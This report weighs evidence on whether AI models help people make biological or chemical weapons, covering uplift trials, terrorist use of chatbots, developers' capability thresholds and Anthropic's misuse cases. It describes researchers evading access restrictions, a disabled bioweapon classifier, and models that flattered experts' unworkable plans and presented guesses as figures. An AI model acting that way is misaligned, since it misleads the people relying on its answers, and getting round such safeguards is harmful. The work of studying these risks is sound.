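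The evidence that people able to make biological weapons are less willing to use them is weaker than it looks. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, Transformer notes, and biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concludes that having the skills does not make people want to use such a weapon. But suppose that only one person in a million, educated or not, wants to use one. We would then expect to find 0.25 such people among the 250,000 who graduate over 25 years. The rarity of attacks by biologists is therefore consistent with education making people safer, but also with would-be mass murderers being very rare at any level of education.

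Amodei's conclusion depends little on which explanation is right. One person in a million is 8,000 people worldwide, and nearly all of them currently lack the skill. His argument requires only that far more people have the wish than have both the wish and the skill, and that AI would supply most of what the others lack. Nobody can settle the second point by thinking about motives.

Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" extends his earlier argument about immense destructive power in many hands. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and none has been black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom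 calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world cannot reliably solve problems that require all countries to act together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

Besides weapons that are easy to make, Bostrom describes a danger in which powerful states each come to see an advantage in striking first, although none of them wants a ruined world. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people, which is far short of extinction, so his hypothesis could be true even if there were no risk of extinction.

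### A model of capable attackers

Some invented numbers show how much depends on skill. Suppose 100 people in the world intend to cause unlimited harm, and 1 in 1,000 of them has the skill to try. The expected number of capable attackers is

100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

If AI raised the share with the skill to 1 in 10, the expected number would be

100 × 0.1 = 10.

Nobody's intentions change in this example. If each of the 100 people's chance of having the skill is independent of the others', raising that chance from 0.1% to 10% raises the probability of at least one capable attacker from about 9.5% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) to more than 99.99% (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰). When the chance is 0.1%, the most likely reason for the absence of an attack is that nobody has both the intent and the skill. At 10%, about ten people would be expected to have both, so something else would have to stop them.

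The police could find would-be attackers before they act, and AI may help because planning with a chatbot can leave a record. In April 2025 the Austrian police arrested an 18-year-old in Vienna who admired Islamic State. Broekaert and Clarke report that investigators found chat logs full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives, but no imminent plot. Some attackers lose their nerve, and many who go ahead fail because of stress or inexperience. If ten people planned attacks, the police stopped half of them, half of the rest gave up and nine in ten of the remaining attempts failed, we would expect 0.25 successful attacks.

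Even then, a successful attack would fall far short of extinction. In the model, a person either has the skill or lacks it, but AI might give many people enough skill for a local attack without giving anyone enough for a global one.

Other omissions make the model understate the danger. The number of people with the intent may rise above 100, because a chatbot that validates a lonely man's grievances could lead him to form it, and one famous success would attract imitators. The model also leaves out groups. Ten people who each know part of a task may succeed where ten people working alone would fail, although a group is easier for the police to infiltrate.

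### What terrorists do with AI

Many terrorism researchers doubt that the share with the skill will rise in this way, or that terrorists would use it. Byman and Subrahmanian describe terrorist groups as conservative, because a failed experiment can expose members to the police and waste scarce money, while familiar methods already kill and frighten people. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Al-Qaeda put serious resources into chemical and biological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s, but it carried out its worst attack by hijacking airliners. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, and to matter at least as much for propaganda, recruitment and fraud.

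Broekaert and Clarke also stress that much of an armed group's skill comes from practice. Islamic State became expert at making vehicle bombs through long trial and error in Iraq and Syria. Towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, the quality of its bombs fell, mainly because so many of its engineers had died and written instructions could not replace them. Broekaert and Clarke conclude that AI makes the worst cases more severe but the more likely ones only moderately more severe, although small gains in efficiency can add up.

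Ryan Brobst, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is concerned about the more likely attacks. In Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, he argues that AI companies have concentrated on the threat from weapons of mass destruction and neglected the threat from ordinary guns and bombs. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 killed 168 people, far more than the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, and he attributes much of the difference to knowledge and planning, which AI can supply. More attacks as deadly as Oklahoma City's would be dreadful but would not threaten humanity's survival.

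The sceptics have a good record. Governments have overestimated terrorists' weapons, and fear of those weapons helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. But the sceptics' evidence comes mostly from organisations with political aims, which were never the most likely to want unlimited harm. It is a much weaker guide to a future group like Aum, or to a loner who has no followers to lose and does not mind if his methods are unreliable.

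In July 2026 a University of Cambridge study challenged part of the sceptical view. Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, in 57 face-to-face sessions. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, they told her that both main factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other tools to plan operations, solve problems with weapons and review attacks afterwards. Foreign jihadists came to train selected commanders between 2023 and 2025, and some 30 to 50 people attended one session. The factions then set up special AI units with paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so they sent questions up the chain of command and the units answered them.

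The former members believed this had helped. One recalled sending 200 fighters into an operation and losing 60, and said the group had since learned from AI that 20 are sometimes enough. Another told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy" (Washington Examiner, *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026). In an interview with the news agency AFP, Juelich said that jihadists have long used the internet, but that step-by-step answers to their specific questions are new (eNCA, *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*).

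These are recollections, and people who have left an armed movement may exaggerate or misremember. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*, which draws on the full 93-page report, notes that the report contains no forensic evidence or records from the AI companies, and that Juelich could not independently confirm several of the claims. She describes the gains former members perceived but does not measure them, and she does not claim that AI enabled any attack the group could not otherwise have carried out.

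Despite those limits, the interviews are evidence against the belief that jihadists have been slow to adopt AI and use it mainly for propaganda. They support the sceptics' view of what terrorists want from AI. Juelich describes it as an "operational assistant" that helps with everyday problems, and Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* likewise concludes that AI is making existing violence more efficient without creating new kinds of violence.

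Some of the former members were open to the idea of mass-casualty weapons, although the group's use of AI has so far been conventional. But an organisation with trained staff and paid accounts could use a more capable model as soon as it got access to one. Boko Haram's insurgency has used guns, bombs and raids to kill more than 35,000 people in 17 years, or about 0.0004% of humanity. A pandemic would also reach northeast Nigeria, where its factions live among the people they recruit from.

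## How much do current models help someone make a biological or chemical weapon?

Experiments can partly show whether AI can give a would-be mass murderer the skills he lacks. The most careful work has been in biology, where tests range from written questions to eight weeks in a laboratory. Models do far better on written tests than their users do in the laboratory, and much of the disagreement about present risk is about how long that gap will last.

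### Two kinds of uplift

An AI model could help a novice make an existing weapon (novice uplift), which would increase the number of people who could carry out an attack. It could also help a trained biologist make something worse than any known disease (expert uplift), which would increase the harm that the worst attack could do.

Expert uplift matters more for existential risk than novice uplift. A novice who recreated a known disease could cause a global catastrophe but would probably leave billions of survivors. A threat to the whole species would require a pathogen with a combination of properties that nature has not produced, and whoever developed it would need enough expertise to recognise which of a model's ideas were good. Novice uplift could still become important if experts made such a pathogen and published their method, because a model that helped novices copy known diseases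 might help them copy that one too.

The worst chemical attack would probably kill fewer people than the worst biological one, because chemicals don't reproduce. An attacker who wants twice as many victims needs roughly twice as much of the chemical, delivered to the right places. Aum Shinrikyo had substantial resources, but its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 or 14 people. AI could make chemical attacks more common or more deadly without making extinction much more likely. The main trials measuring how much AI helps attackers have been in biology, so there is little direct evidence for chemical weapons.

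### Written tests

SecureBio, a non-profit, developed the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix failed laboratory experiments. Each question comes with a list of statements, and a correct answer must select all the true ones and no others. Five statements allow 32 possible combinations, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time.

According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts who took portions of the test averaged only 22%, while recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%, about as well as teams of top virologists. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave the test to novices with and without AI.

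| Who took the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists, without AI | 22.2% |
| Novices with the internet and AI models from 2025 | 27.7% |
| Recent models alone | 55–61% |

Novices without AI did little better than guessing, but novices with AI beat the experts' average. The comparison with the experts is not quite fair, because they had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the study aimed to give novices ample time. A higher score also doesn't show that a novice has a virologist's expertise, because virologists know a great deal that the test doesn't cover.

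*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and does not measure "end-to-end biological misuse capability". Scores from different reports may not be comparable. Hindustan Times puts the number of questions at 322, but the Beam report counts 279 and gives results only for the 107 that need no images.

Written tests are also becoming less useful for comparing models, and a high score on an older test is no longer very informative. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, an August 2026 RAND study (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), concluded that many biology tasks had become uninformative. The recent gains it found were mostly on difficult tasks that may bear on real-world risk.

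### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested what people could do with AI over hours of work, since earlier tests had mostly asked a model single questions. They used eight sets of computer-based biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions over two months, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds, worked on longer problems that required programming, usually one each, either with or without AI.

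Average accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, though more than four in five answers were still wrong. Zhang and colleagues describe this as being 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase.

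AI helped on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the remaining set, a long virology problem, the group without AI scored 58% and the group with AI scored 53%, a difference too small to mean much. Everyone had received the most relevant scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage because participants no longer had to find the information themselves. If they are right, some of AI's benefit on the other tasks came from faster searching. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is weak evidence either way.

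The novices often did worse with the models than the models did alone. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI averaged 25%. About half the participants expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models, so they may sometimes have chosen the wrong one. Participants with AI were also overconfident, which would be dangerous in a laboratory. When they said they were completely confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for people without AI.

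Nearly 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. But the virology questions contained no explicitly hazardous material, so safeguards were less likely to block them. Zhang and colleagues therefore go too far, at least for those questions, in concluding that safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use. The study is much stronger evidence that AI gives novices access to specialist knowledge than that it would help them finish a weapon.

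### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The most realistic published test took place in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the developers' safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, describes it as the largest and longest of its kind in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

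The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They had up to 39 sessions of four hours each and could try again as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

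Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. A difference of one person could easily be chance, so the result does not show that AI made people worse at the tasks.

The trial also doesn't show that AI made no difference, because with so few successes it could easily have missed a real effect. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial like theirs would detect an effect only about 36% of the time if AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, and about 75% of the time if AI tripled them.

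The researchers also combined results from all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they devised after the trial and had not registered in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate hindrance and more than a doubling of the success rate, but the estimated chance of some benefit was about 85%.

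For the whole core sequence, the estimated success rate with a model was 1.32 times the rate with the internet alone, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, about 8.7% would succeed with a model at the central estimate, and about 15.5% at the top of the interval. Most novices would still fail at the higher rate, but an increase that large would be serious if many people were trying.

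Other results suggested that AI helped. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the group without AI. With AI, 69% managed to keep cells alive, compared with 55% without it, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. Given more time, this progress might have led to more completions, but the eight-week trial was too short to test that.

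The trial was easier than a real attack in several ways. Participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials, or combine the separate tasks into one project. The virus was harmless, so they weren't in danger if they infected themselves. They also didn't have to produce large quantities or work in secret. As the failures of Aum Shinrikyo showed, an attacker who solves the scientific problems can still fail at any of these.

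In other ways the trial was harder than a real attack might be. A patient attacker could take years instead of eight weeks, and could become far better at using AI than someone with four hours of training. The trial also used models from mid-2025. Four new leading models with better biological abilities appeared in the six months it took to publish the results, according to Hindustan Times. Active Site has scheduled a second trial for later in 2026. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

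A larger uplift in the laboratory would raise the risk of an outbreak by a smaller proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. This is an opinion, but a reasonable one, because novices with AI are only one possible source of an outbreak. A laboratory accident or an attacker who did not need AI could also cause one.

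### Wrong advice and tacit knowledge

AI did not help more partly because it often gave bad advice. Hong and colleagues examined participants' conversations with the models and found that people could get usable instructions for routine procedures. Tasks that depended on exact genetic information went worse because the models frequently gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but about the same share of its requests were correct. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

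People who used the models heavily were no more likely to keep cells alive than people who used them lightly. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it was less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

In an account of lessons from the trial, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, lists finding a model's errors in hundreds of pages of conversations as an unsolved problem. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year. By METR's figures, the virology test cost about $0.4 million to develop and another well-known biology test cost $2.9 million. Money is therefore not the main reason for the shortage of laboratory trials, but time may be, because developers release new models faster than researchers can test the old ones.

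Many biologists believe that the deeper obstacle is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that leading models could reliably write instructions for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, replies that making a deadly agent is not as simple as following such instructions. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who interviewed people from cold war weapons programmes, adds that people who need a model's help won't know when its advice is bad.

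The trial only partly supports this view. Its organisers expected keeping cells alive to be difficult because it requires clean technique and a trained eye, which people usually learn from a mentor. But more than half of the novices with only the internet managed it. Nearly everyone failed some other tasks, including one where the models made factual errors. A model can correct a wrong sequence without bench practice, and Torres says that newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but false ones. If that is right, some of the difficulty that looked like a lack of tacit knowledge could shrink as models improve, even if people's hands-on skills do not.

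The sceptics still have the better explanation of why Aum failed and why the Soviet programme needed thousands of staff. Real projects go wrong in ways that no one has written down, and a novice may not notice what to ask about. But a model that can examine a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what to change would give some of the help a mentor does. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the number of pictures people uploaded did not predict their success at keeping cells alive.

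Luca Righetti, another senior author, thinks people should not dismiss the fact that any novices completed the core tasks. He is right that their success shows how accessible modern biology has become, but it isn't evidence of uplift from AI, since more people succeeded without AI than with it.

### Do experts gain more?

Experts are more likely to notice when a model gives a false answer, so models could help them more than novices in practice, even though experts have less to learn. Cassidy Nelson, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, expects people with advanced degrees in biology to be more likely than novices to benefit. Anthropic's tests provide some support for her view. Biologists with doctorates who used its models worked much faster and wrote better plans for complex virology experiments than those who used only the internet.

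All of their plans nevertheless contained errors serious enough to make the experiment fail. Anthropic's evaluators also found that when an expert proposed something unworkable, the models often developed the idea further instead of suggesting another approach. One evaluator noted that Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, recommended steps "which would actually guarantee failure". Encouraging bad ideas would particularly affect an expert who wanted something unprecedented, because there would be no published result to check the idea against.

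These were tests of plans, and much less is known about what experts achieve with AI in a laboratory. Torres says the field lacks good data on whether AI makes the most difference to experienced laboratory scientists or to people who are unusually good at using AI. For existential risk, this is the largest gap in the evidence. Part of it will remain for legal and ethical reasons, because making components of a biological weapon to measure uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention.

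### Viruses with genomes written by AI

Experts can also use biological design tools, specialised AI models that learn from biological data and predict or design molecules or genomes. In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported using such tools to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people. The researchers made and tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Some outcompeted the natural virus the team had based them on. The team hopes designed phages will help treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

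This was a real advance in what experts can do, since the tool produced working genomes that do not exist in nature, but it was far from producing a human pathogen. The natural virus is one of the smallest and best studied, with a genome of about 5,400 letters, compared with about 30,000 for the coronavirus that causes Covid-19. The researchers could test a design by seeing whether it killed bacteria in the laboratory. Someone designing a disease to be both deadly and highly contagious in people would have no comparably quick test, and results from cells or animals might not carry over to humans. The developers had also left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the tools' training data, although someone else could train a tool on them.

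According to Hindustan Times, a study for America's Department of War concluded that design tools could one day change genomes to make pathogens more virulent, more transmissible and more resistant to treatment. That capability would be closer to existential risk than anything novices did in the Active Site trial, but nobody has shown publicly that a tool can design those traits together in a human pathogen.

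Most of these tools now require an expert user. That may change too, because *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can carry out the first steps of using them.

### Five cases at Anthropic

Trials show what volunteers can do with AI, but not who is using it for dangerous biology elsewhere. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases from the company's own platform. Anthropic believed that no company had shared such evidence before. All five cases involved researchers whose work could support either medicine or weapons, and who had evaded Anthropic's restrictions on where people may use its models. Anthropic withheld their names and countries and did not claim that they intended harm.

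| Research | What Claude did | Did safeguards intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread better and evade immunity | Later edited some of the research documents | Yes, they blocked the original funding application |
| Adapting highly lethal bird flu to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing over several weeks | Yes, they confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
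| How poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Drafted a whole funding application in about an hour | No, the stated aim was to weaken a virus |
| A collection of venom molecules, mainly for new painkillers | Helped build the collection and a system to improve the molecules | Largely not |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and co-wrote progress reports | Largely not |

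The bird flu and chikungunya work is the most relevant to extreme harm, because both projects concerned how a virus might spread more easily. This strain of bird flu has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, but it does not yet spread efficiently between humans. Anthropic thought the chikungunya project was more worrying because the researchers planned to work at a military institute. It banned the accounts, but the intermediary that gave the researchers access to Claude was back within days and began sending sensitive requests to other companies' models. The venoms and toxins cannot spread from person to person, so the harm from a weapon based on them would be limited, as it is with a chemical weapon.

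Anthropic explicitly estimated uplift only for the bird flu project. It judged that Claude's contribution was limited and mainly clerical, and that a more capable model would have helped substantially more. The poxvirus application involved one of those more capable models, Opus 5, which supplied the central hypothesis and the experimental design. A scientist might need weeks to write such an application, so the model may have saved a lot of time. But the application is only a plan, and conversation records include no comparison group for judging what the same scientist would have done without AI.

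Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of use of Claude by institutions linked to adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic said its cases were not evidence that Claude was currently making a biological threat imminent. The cases do show that well-trained scientists with state support want to use these models for research that could be dangerous. Previous studies could not have shown this because they looked at novices.

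### What scientists make of the cases

Scientists disagreed about how alarming this was. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of research that makes viruses more dangerous, collected many of their comments. Marc Eloit, formerly of the Institut Pasteur, thought that researchers could have achieved the same results without AI in every example he had seen. But he also thought that AI put such work within reach of more people and might discover entirely new ways to make viruses more virulent. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, said that current chatbots had not transformed the threat but that models built specifically for biology might.

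Kristian Andersen called the work "just basic research" and worried that companies could decide which science was too dangerous and shut it down. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, said nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to know about the scientists' publications, institutions and funding. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology saw no sign of an imminent attack, but he was very worried about biology speeding up while medical supply chains were fragile and trust in health authorities was falling.

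Andy Weber, a former American assistant secretary of defence, told The New York Times in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) that Russia, China and North Korea were still developing biological weapons, so it was imperative to keep the most capable models from their researchers. The cases Anthropic reported don't establish that any of the researchers involved worked on a weapon.

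Wain-Hobson complained that none of the scientists in the press reports mentioned how the researchers had hidden their identities, which he thought conscientious scientists would not do. But Anthropic does not offer its models where these researchers work, so anyone there who wants to use Claude has a reason to hide their identity, even if they are studying painkillers. That explanation fits the toxin researcher less well, because he or she told Claude to describe the toxin and viral proteins vaguely in progress reports meant for the national research programme, not for Anthropic.

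## What do developers and independent assessors conclude about current models?

Developers use these tests and cases to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the company defines in advance and that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have treated their recent leading models as if they could seriously help novices make known weapons. Anthropic has also concluded that none of its models can yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. None of these thresholds measures the risk of human extinction, although people sometimes read the companies' conclusions as statements about it.

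### What the thresholds measure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and to use it. A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts now needed to develop a novel weapon, so that a well-funded team would no longer have to recruit one of the world's few leading specialists.

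OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of risk. In biology, a High model could help someone with basic training make a known threat. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could run the whole process through laboratory equipment without human help. These levels roughly match CB-1 and CB-2, except that the definition of CB-2 doesn't include full automation.

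OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit how many attacks people can carry out. It rates a model Critical if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, which it defines as the minimum abilities with which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The misuse levels cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company also uses lower "alert thresholds" to warn that a model is approaching a critical level.

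| Developer | Thresholds | Harm the thresholds refer to | Separate measure of existential harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 and CB-2 | Catastrophic damage, without a number | No |
| OpenAI | High and Critical | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | No |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | Severe harm, without a number | No |

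Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk comes closest to including extinction. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) uses the term for the most severe harms from advanced AI, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and not in the sense of California's SB 53. For novel weapons, Anthropic means damage far beyond that of Covid-19. But a pandemic that killed 200 million people, perhaps ten times as many as Covid-19, would still leave 97.5% of humanity alive. A rating for "catastrophic" risk covers both that pandemic and extinction, and Anthropic does not estimate them separately.

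### The newest verdicts

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted organisations can use Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, this is because the model's skill in biology and cybersecurity could do harm as well as good. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

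*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes many of the results behind that decision. In one exercise, teams used the model to produce scientific plans within 16 hours. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 15 working days without the model. Their equivalent estimate for plans made with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September, was 8.4 days. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model. But no plan has so far scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was also wrong about which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

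Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was probably below CB-2, but he wanted to know what score would have put it above that threshold. Anthropic had not named one beforehand, which is a serious gap in the method. If it had, working seven times as fast might have seemed enough to cross the threshold. Without a set figure, the company can treat each new result as a modest improvement on the last, and Mowshowitz doubts that this approach would catch a sudden change in advance.

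OpenAI treated all three versions of GPT-5.6 as High in both biology and cybersecurity, but its verdicts on the two fields later differed. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and in September it named Astra as its first model at that level.

OpenAI tried a new test of whether the later GPT-6.2 Astra could think of new biological threats. Two leading experts in pandemic science questioned a version without safeguards, using the kind of vague requests that an attacker without specialist knowledge might make. They concluded that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats, as quoted by Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. This is direct evidence about the ability that matters most for existential risk, but it comes from two people, who deliberately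 gave the model much less guidance than an expert attacker would.

OpenAI also had an outside firm, Sequitur Research, test how much of a simulated laboratory project the model could complete alone. The project would take several weeks in a real laboratory, and the model had to recover from its own experimental mistakes. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying, so a high score could not have changed its verdict.

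Google DeepMind's results are less informative about biology. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party record, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Google has since released newer models, and a cyber rating for an older model is weak evidence of how much the newer ones could contribute to a weapon.

### From evidence to a verdict on Mythos 5.1

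Anthropic published a fuller account of how it assessed Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026. Most of the assessment used a "helpful-only" version, which Anthropic had not trained to refuse harmful requests. Experts in biological and chemical defence tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with it. They then scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or web search) to 4 (the rare insights of a world-leading expert).

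The biologists gave a median score of 2, which means the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring subjects. Two chemists thought it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody has yet given any Anthropic model a 4. The experts considered most of the scenarios largely feasible, but they had guided the model themselves, so their own judgement may account for much of the scenarios' feasibility.

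The model's mistakes explain why Anthropic put it below CB-2. It made tenfold errors when scaling up, presented guesses as figures, and reassured users about practical obstacles until someone challenged it. It also kept proposing the same design however users phrased the request. Users who knew the subject caught more of the errors, while others carried them into their plans. The model has therefore not replaced an expert, because a team still needs one to catch its mistakes.

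Another exercise, run by Anthropic and Frontier Design Group, gave some evidence on the other side. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using AI, planned a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Their teams' plans scored slightly higher on average than the other three, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best team without a plant disease specialist beat one of the teams with one on every measure. Frontier Design Group concluded that the model had largely closed the expertise gap in this scenario.

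The exercise shows that expertise can matter less on some tasks, but not that a weapons project could do without it. The specialists were not among the few world leaders whom CB-2 is about, and everyone wrote a plan without carrying it out. With only five teams, one unusually good biologist could also have changed the result.

Automated tests played a bigger part in the CB-1 finding. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, far above the experts' average. On a test of whether models can evade DNA order screening, Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that a passing score means the result would work in reality.

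Even the CB-1 verdict is partly a precaution. Anthropic says in its summary that it judges the model to have CB-1 capabilities, but in the detailed section it says that this is difficult to establish with full confidence and that it treats its models "conservatively". Anthropic first released a model with the corresponding safeguards in May 2025. In the Active Site trial that summer, novices with leading models completed the core laboratory tasks no more often than novices without them. A developer's decision to treat a model as dangerous therefore does not show that the model has been much help to anyone in a laboratory.

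Given these weaknesses, Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 is probably correct, but the evidence for it is weaker than the document's length suggests. Only three chemists scored the model, and their scores spanned almost the whole scale. The helpful-only version also sometimes refused or underperformed on biology tasks, although Anthropic believes this made no significant difference.

The model may also have had too few resources on one automated test, which compared its work on a biological design problem with that of 57 human participants. The participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and up to one million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), which would cost about $50 at the public price. Models often do better on hard problems when they can process more text, and a serious attacker would spend more than $50. Anthropic could settle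 this by publishing scores at several budgets.

METR tested the model's ability to do AI research, but nobody outside Anthropic published a comparable judgement of the company's conclusion about biological weapons. Readers cannot check that conclusion themselves because much of the evidence has to stay secret. An outside assessor could examine the full results under a confidentiality agreement and publish only a conclusion.

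### The August Risk Report and the eleven-month gap

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which cover all its models and safeguards together. In the February 2026 report, it rated the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel ones "low", with substantial uncertainty. The executive summary gives no probability for either rating.

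Anthropic treats its leading models as capable of helping with known weapons, so a low rating for known weapons depends mainly on the company's safeguards. These include classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. The rating for novel weapons depends mainly on the models' inability to help enough. A failure of the classifiers would threaten the rating for known weapons much more directly than the rating for novel ones.

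Such a failure began in May 2025 and went unnoticed until April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting intended for internal use had switched off the biological classifiers on the platforms where contractors help train Claude by giving feedback. By the time anyone noticed, about 50,000 people had generated around 133 million exchanges, and most of these people could ask whatever they liked. The setting had also turned off the logging of dangerous conversations, so nobody who could have investigated was alerted.

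Outside companies had hired and vetted these contractors. Many of those companies could not have screened out even the relatively unskilled attackers that CB-1 describes, and Anthropic acknowledged that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of them.

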